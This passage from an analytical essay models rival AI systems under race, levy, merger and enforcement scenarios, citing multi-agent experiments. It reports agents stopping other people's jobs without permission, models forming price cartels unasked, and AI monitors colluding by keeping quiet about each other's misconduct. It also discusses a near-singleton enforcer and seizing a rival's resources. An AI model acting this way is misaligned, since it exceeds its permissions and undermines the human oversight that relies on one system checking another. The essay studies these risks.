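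The models also include the income that teams earn during the race. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), teams divide each round's market in proportion to their speed, so an unsafe team that is 1.5 times as fast as a safe rival gets 60% of the market. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers find out a team is unsafe and refuse to buy from it. If safety measures cost nothing, a one-in-six chance of discovery cancels the gain in market share, since five sixths of 60% is the 50% that the team would have had by being safe.

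These results support agreements on safety much better than a levy for outsiders. The models measure outcomes by what the teams gain, so they leave out the people who would have received the gift. Skipping a gift carries no risk of disaster, so it falls in the low-risk range, where sanctions count as over-regulation in the models. Voluntary promises wouldn't help the recipients either, because a selfish AI wouldn't make one.

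Experiments suggest that an agreement might come under most strain when one system falls behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play an AI race game and found that those who fell behind took more risks. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had leading AI models play the same game, and they followed more extreme policies than people did. Signers of a levy agreement could let a system that had fallen behind pay later, but this would give every system a reason to look worse off than it is.

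### Building an enforcer together

Rival AI systems might not have to inspect each other if they built a new system together. They could design it openly, agree on its rules and give it the power to collect the levy and punish evaders. Each rival would then have to understand only the new system, which could be much simpler than the other rival.

Such an enforcer needs enough power to overrule any of its makers, so they have to trust it before they can use it to control each other. They could reduce the risk by handing over resources gradually. If each transferred 1% at a time and checked that the others had done the same, a cheat could gain at most 1% before the rest stopped. This still wouldn't reveal reserves that a rival had never declared. An enforcer with authority over everyone would also be close to a singleton, with the dangers that involves.

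More radically, the rivals could merge. Millidge suggests that AI systems might combine their goals into a joint "utility function", a rule that scores outcomes, and then act as one agent. Suppose the generous AI and its rival each have 100 units, and a war between them would destroy 20% of the total and leave the winner with the rest. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting would get it 80 units on average. If they merged, 100 units would go toward each one's goals, and they would not have to compete with each other again.

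The terms of the merger would matter a great deal to people who depend on gifts. Suppose the joint rule gives 1 point for each unit spent on expansion and 0.9 points for each unit spent on helping people. An agent that maximises its points will spend everything on expansion. To protect its giving, the generous AI would have to insist on a fixed share of output for helping people, or on a rule that gives fewer points for each additional unit of expansion.

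### One agent for everybody

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent that served several people with teams in which each person had their own agent. The agents in a team could message each other. The people shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar, and wanted different things from it. The table shows how close two Claude models came to the best possible outcome.

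| Shared resource | One agent for all, Opus 5 | One agent each, Opus 5 | One agent for all, Sonnet 5 | One agent each, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for a software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and the single agent met a particular person's request about twice as often as the teams did.

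Greed explains only a little of the teams' poor results. In the computing task, agents from OpenAI and Alibaba stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission between four and seven times per run, but Opus 5 never did and its teams still did badly. In larger teams, many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. When arranging meals and trips, agents nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often committed to the order before the request arrived.

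Several remedies worked without giving everyone the same agent. In the computing task, Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader with no jobs of its own and told it to put the most valuable work first. Teams of four and eight then did better than the single agent. In the meals and trips task, the researchers blocked orders until the agent had read its messages. When they reran failed cases, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time with this check and 46% without it.

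For a levy, this suggests having one agent collect and distribute the money, so that no payment is missed because a message was lost or because everyone waited for someone else to take the lead. But the single agent in these experiments had no side to favor, and no agent was trying to outgrow another. The generous AI and its rival would first have to agree on an agent they both trusted.

### The same tools against people

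Anything that helps AI systems keep promises to one another also helps them conspire. Models in the vending tests formed price cartels without being asked and with no way to enforce them. Binding contracts could make such cartels much harder to break. Suppose ten AI systems each give 1% of their output to people but agree to charge people 5% more. A system that sells its entire output of 10 units to people would give them 0.1 units and take back 0.5 through higher prices.

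Collusion could also defeat human oversight, because developers often use one AI system to check another's work. Suppose each of two systems gains by reporting the other's misconduct, but both do better if both stay silent than if both report. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which people want the players to defect. Duclaux and colleagues therefore use mutual cooperation to represent collusion, so their finding that transparency increases cooperation suggests that it could also increase collusion. They cite the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which some of OpenAI's agents ended their own runs to get information for others.

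Tewolde and colleagues also warn that their mechanisms could support collusion. A program that enforces a levy can enforce a cartel after a few changes, so there is no simple way to allow only good agreements. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers control how much AI agents can learn about each other. For a levy, designers might let systems inspect each other's payment programs but not their reasoning, and let people see everything the systems can see. Readable code would let regulators inspect an agreement before it took effect. They would still need the power to reject it, and the people who received the gifts would need a say in it, since they could lose more from its other terms than they gained from the gifts.

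### Rivals that refuse to sign

Carlsmith's locusts, agents that value expansion for its own sake, have no wish to see anyone's resources go to charity. A locust might still sign if refusing would slow it down. Suppose trade with the signers makes it grow 5% faster and the levy makes it grow 1% slower. It should then join, because it will expand faster overall. But it will leave when it is most dangerous, as soon as it can produce everything it needs by itself.

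To hold their ground against a rival that stays outside, the signers have to slow it down by at least as much as the agreement slows them. Let s be the fraction of output they give away, e the fraction they spend on enforcement, and d the fraction by which enforcement reduces the outsider's growth. They keep pace if:

d ≥ s + e

With a levy of 1% and another 1% for enforcement, the signers must slow the outsider by at least 2%. Nine signers that each produce 10 units a year would have 0.9 units a year for enforcement, which is 9% of the output of an outsider the size of one signer. If the outsider were as large as all nine together, that would be only 1% of its output. So enforcement becomes much harder if the signers wait while the outsider outgrows them.

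The signers would also need to find the outsider's data centres and factories, including hidden ones, and keep its trading partners from supplying it in secret. Each signer would prefer to leave this work to the others, so the agreement would have to require them all to contribute to enforcement as well as to the levy. It would also have to let the outsider regain access by paying what it owed, or the outsider would have no reason to stop resisting.

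If the locust refused even then, the signers would have to seize or destroy what it used to expand. Whether they could depends on whether attack or defence is stronger. If defence is stronger, a locust could not take what the generous AI already had, but the signers could not force the locust to pay either. They would also still have to race it for everything that nobody owned yet.
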